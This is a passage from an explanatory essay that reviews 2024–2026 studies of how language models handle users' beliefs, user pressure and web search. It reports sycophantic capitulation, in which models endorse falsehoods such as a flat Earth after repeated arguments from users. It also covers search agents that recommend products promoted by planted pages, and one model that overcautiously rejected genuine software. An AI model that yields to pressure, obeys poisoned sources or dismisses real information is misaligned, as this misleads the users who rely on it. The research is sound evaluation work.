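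| Whose belief | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Someone else's ("Mary believes") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost no trouble reporting a stranger's false belief, so they can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. When asked about the user's own false belief, they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. Perhaps training had taught them to correct users' mistakes, which would not affect their answers about someone outside the conversation.

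In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (August 2026) showed that the results depend heavily on the verb. They put the first-person question to ten open-weight models using 18 expressions in place of "believe", and subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember", 49 for "I am certain" and 28 for "I believe". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did worse when the claim was true. This reversal makes sense if the models were judging the claim, because a user who doubts a true claim needs correcting.

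Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. The model answers "is it true?" when the user asked "do I believe it?" In 43% of a sample of written reasoning traces, the model mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other traces. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no added instruction, 37.2% when the researchers required the models to check the facts, and 80.7% when they forbade checking.

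Because the right answer is always yes, any change that made the models answer yes more often would look like an improvement. The researchers ruled out this explanation for a different intervention, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim. The model's accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at identifying false claims fell only from 83% to 80%.

Minerva could name the capital of France, and these models could report what a user had just told them, but both misjudged whether the question called for a check. The LLM judges that overrode a wrong answer key made the same kind of mistake as the models in KaBLE. They judged whether an answer was true when the task was to compare two answers.

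### Giving up well-established claims

A model that first rejects a falsehood may accept it if the user keeps pressing. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with five falsehoods: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. They chose these because a person who came to believe one of them would usually have to revise many other beliefs. In conversations of up to 20 turns, they offered no evidence about the claims, but appealed to the model's trust in the user and argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything.

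The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment about the truth. All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, held out longer, and some resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models. But the researchers eventually found a line of argument that worked on each of them.

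This result shows that such failures are possible, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. The researchers held five conversations for each model and claim, and one failure was enough for the model to count as failing. A model that gave in during 20% of conversations would have a $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, chance of failing at least one of five. Suspending judgment is also a milder failure than asserting that the Earth is flat. Friedman asks inquirers to suspend judgment before they reopen a question, but these models suspended judgment without any new evidence to consider.

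Some models did more than concede the claim. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o said that ships fade into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Working out such consequences is typical of belief, but Sokol and colleagues point out that a model would also do it if it were only supposing the claim. They had told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical, and they excluded replies that openly did so. But a model can suppose a claim without saying so, and its reply would look the same as if it believed the claim.

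They suggest measuring whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when the model gives in. It might not, because the best probe tested by von Klinski and colleagues still ranked true answers above false ones during role-play, though only in single exchanges. A simpler test would be to ask the model afterwards for something practical, such as the shortest air route between two distant cities, and see whether its answer still treats the Earth as a globe.

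### Endorsing claims found on the web

An AI system that can search the web can investigate a claim as well as evaluate it, but it then has to decide which pages to believe. In June 2026, Chen, Ren and colleagues measured how often these search agents endorse planted claims in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models handled every request seven times, once with genuine search results and six times with planted pages among them, for a total of 308 cases per model. The researchers used stored search results and published nothing on the web. An agent failed if its final answer recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

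Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of the cases with planted pages. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 31.4%, and the average across all 13 models was 13.4%.

Searching more didn't reliably keep a model from endorsing planted claims. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and endorsed planted claims 9.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied more on knowledge from training, whereas Claude often flagged the planted pages as suspicious and used the other pages to answer.

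The researchers also told three of the more vulnerable models to scrutinise their sources and compare them with one another. The failure rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Some failures had therefore happened because the models didn't examine their sources unless told to. Many others remained, especially for Gemini, and avoiding those required a better check or better evidence.

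A suspicious model can also reject things that are real. In a small additional test, the researchers asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. When all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in none. When the results included planted pages about an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time.
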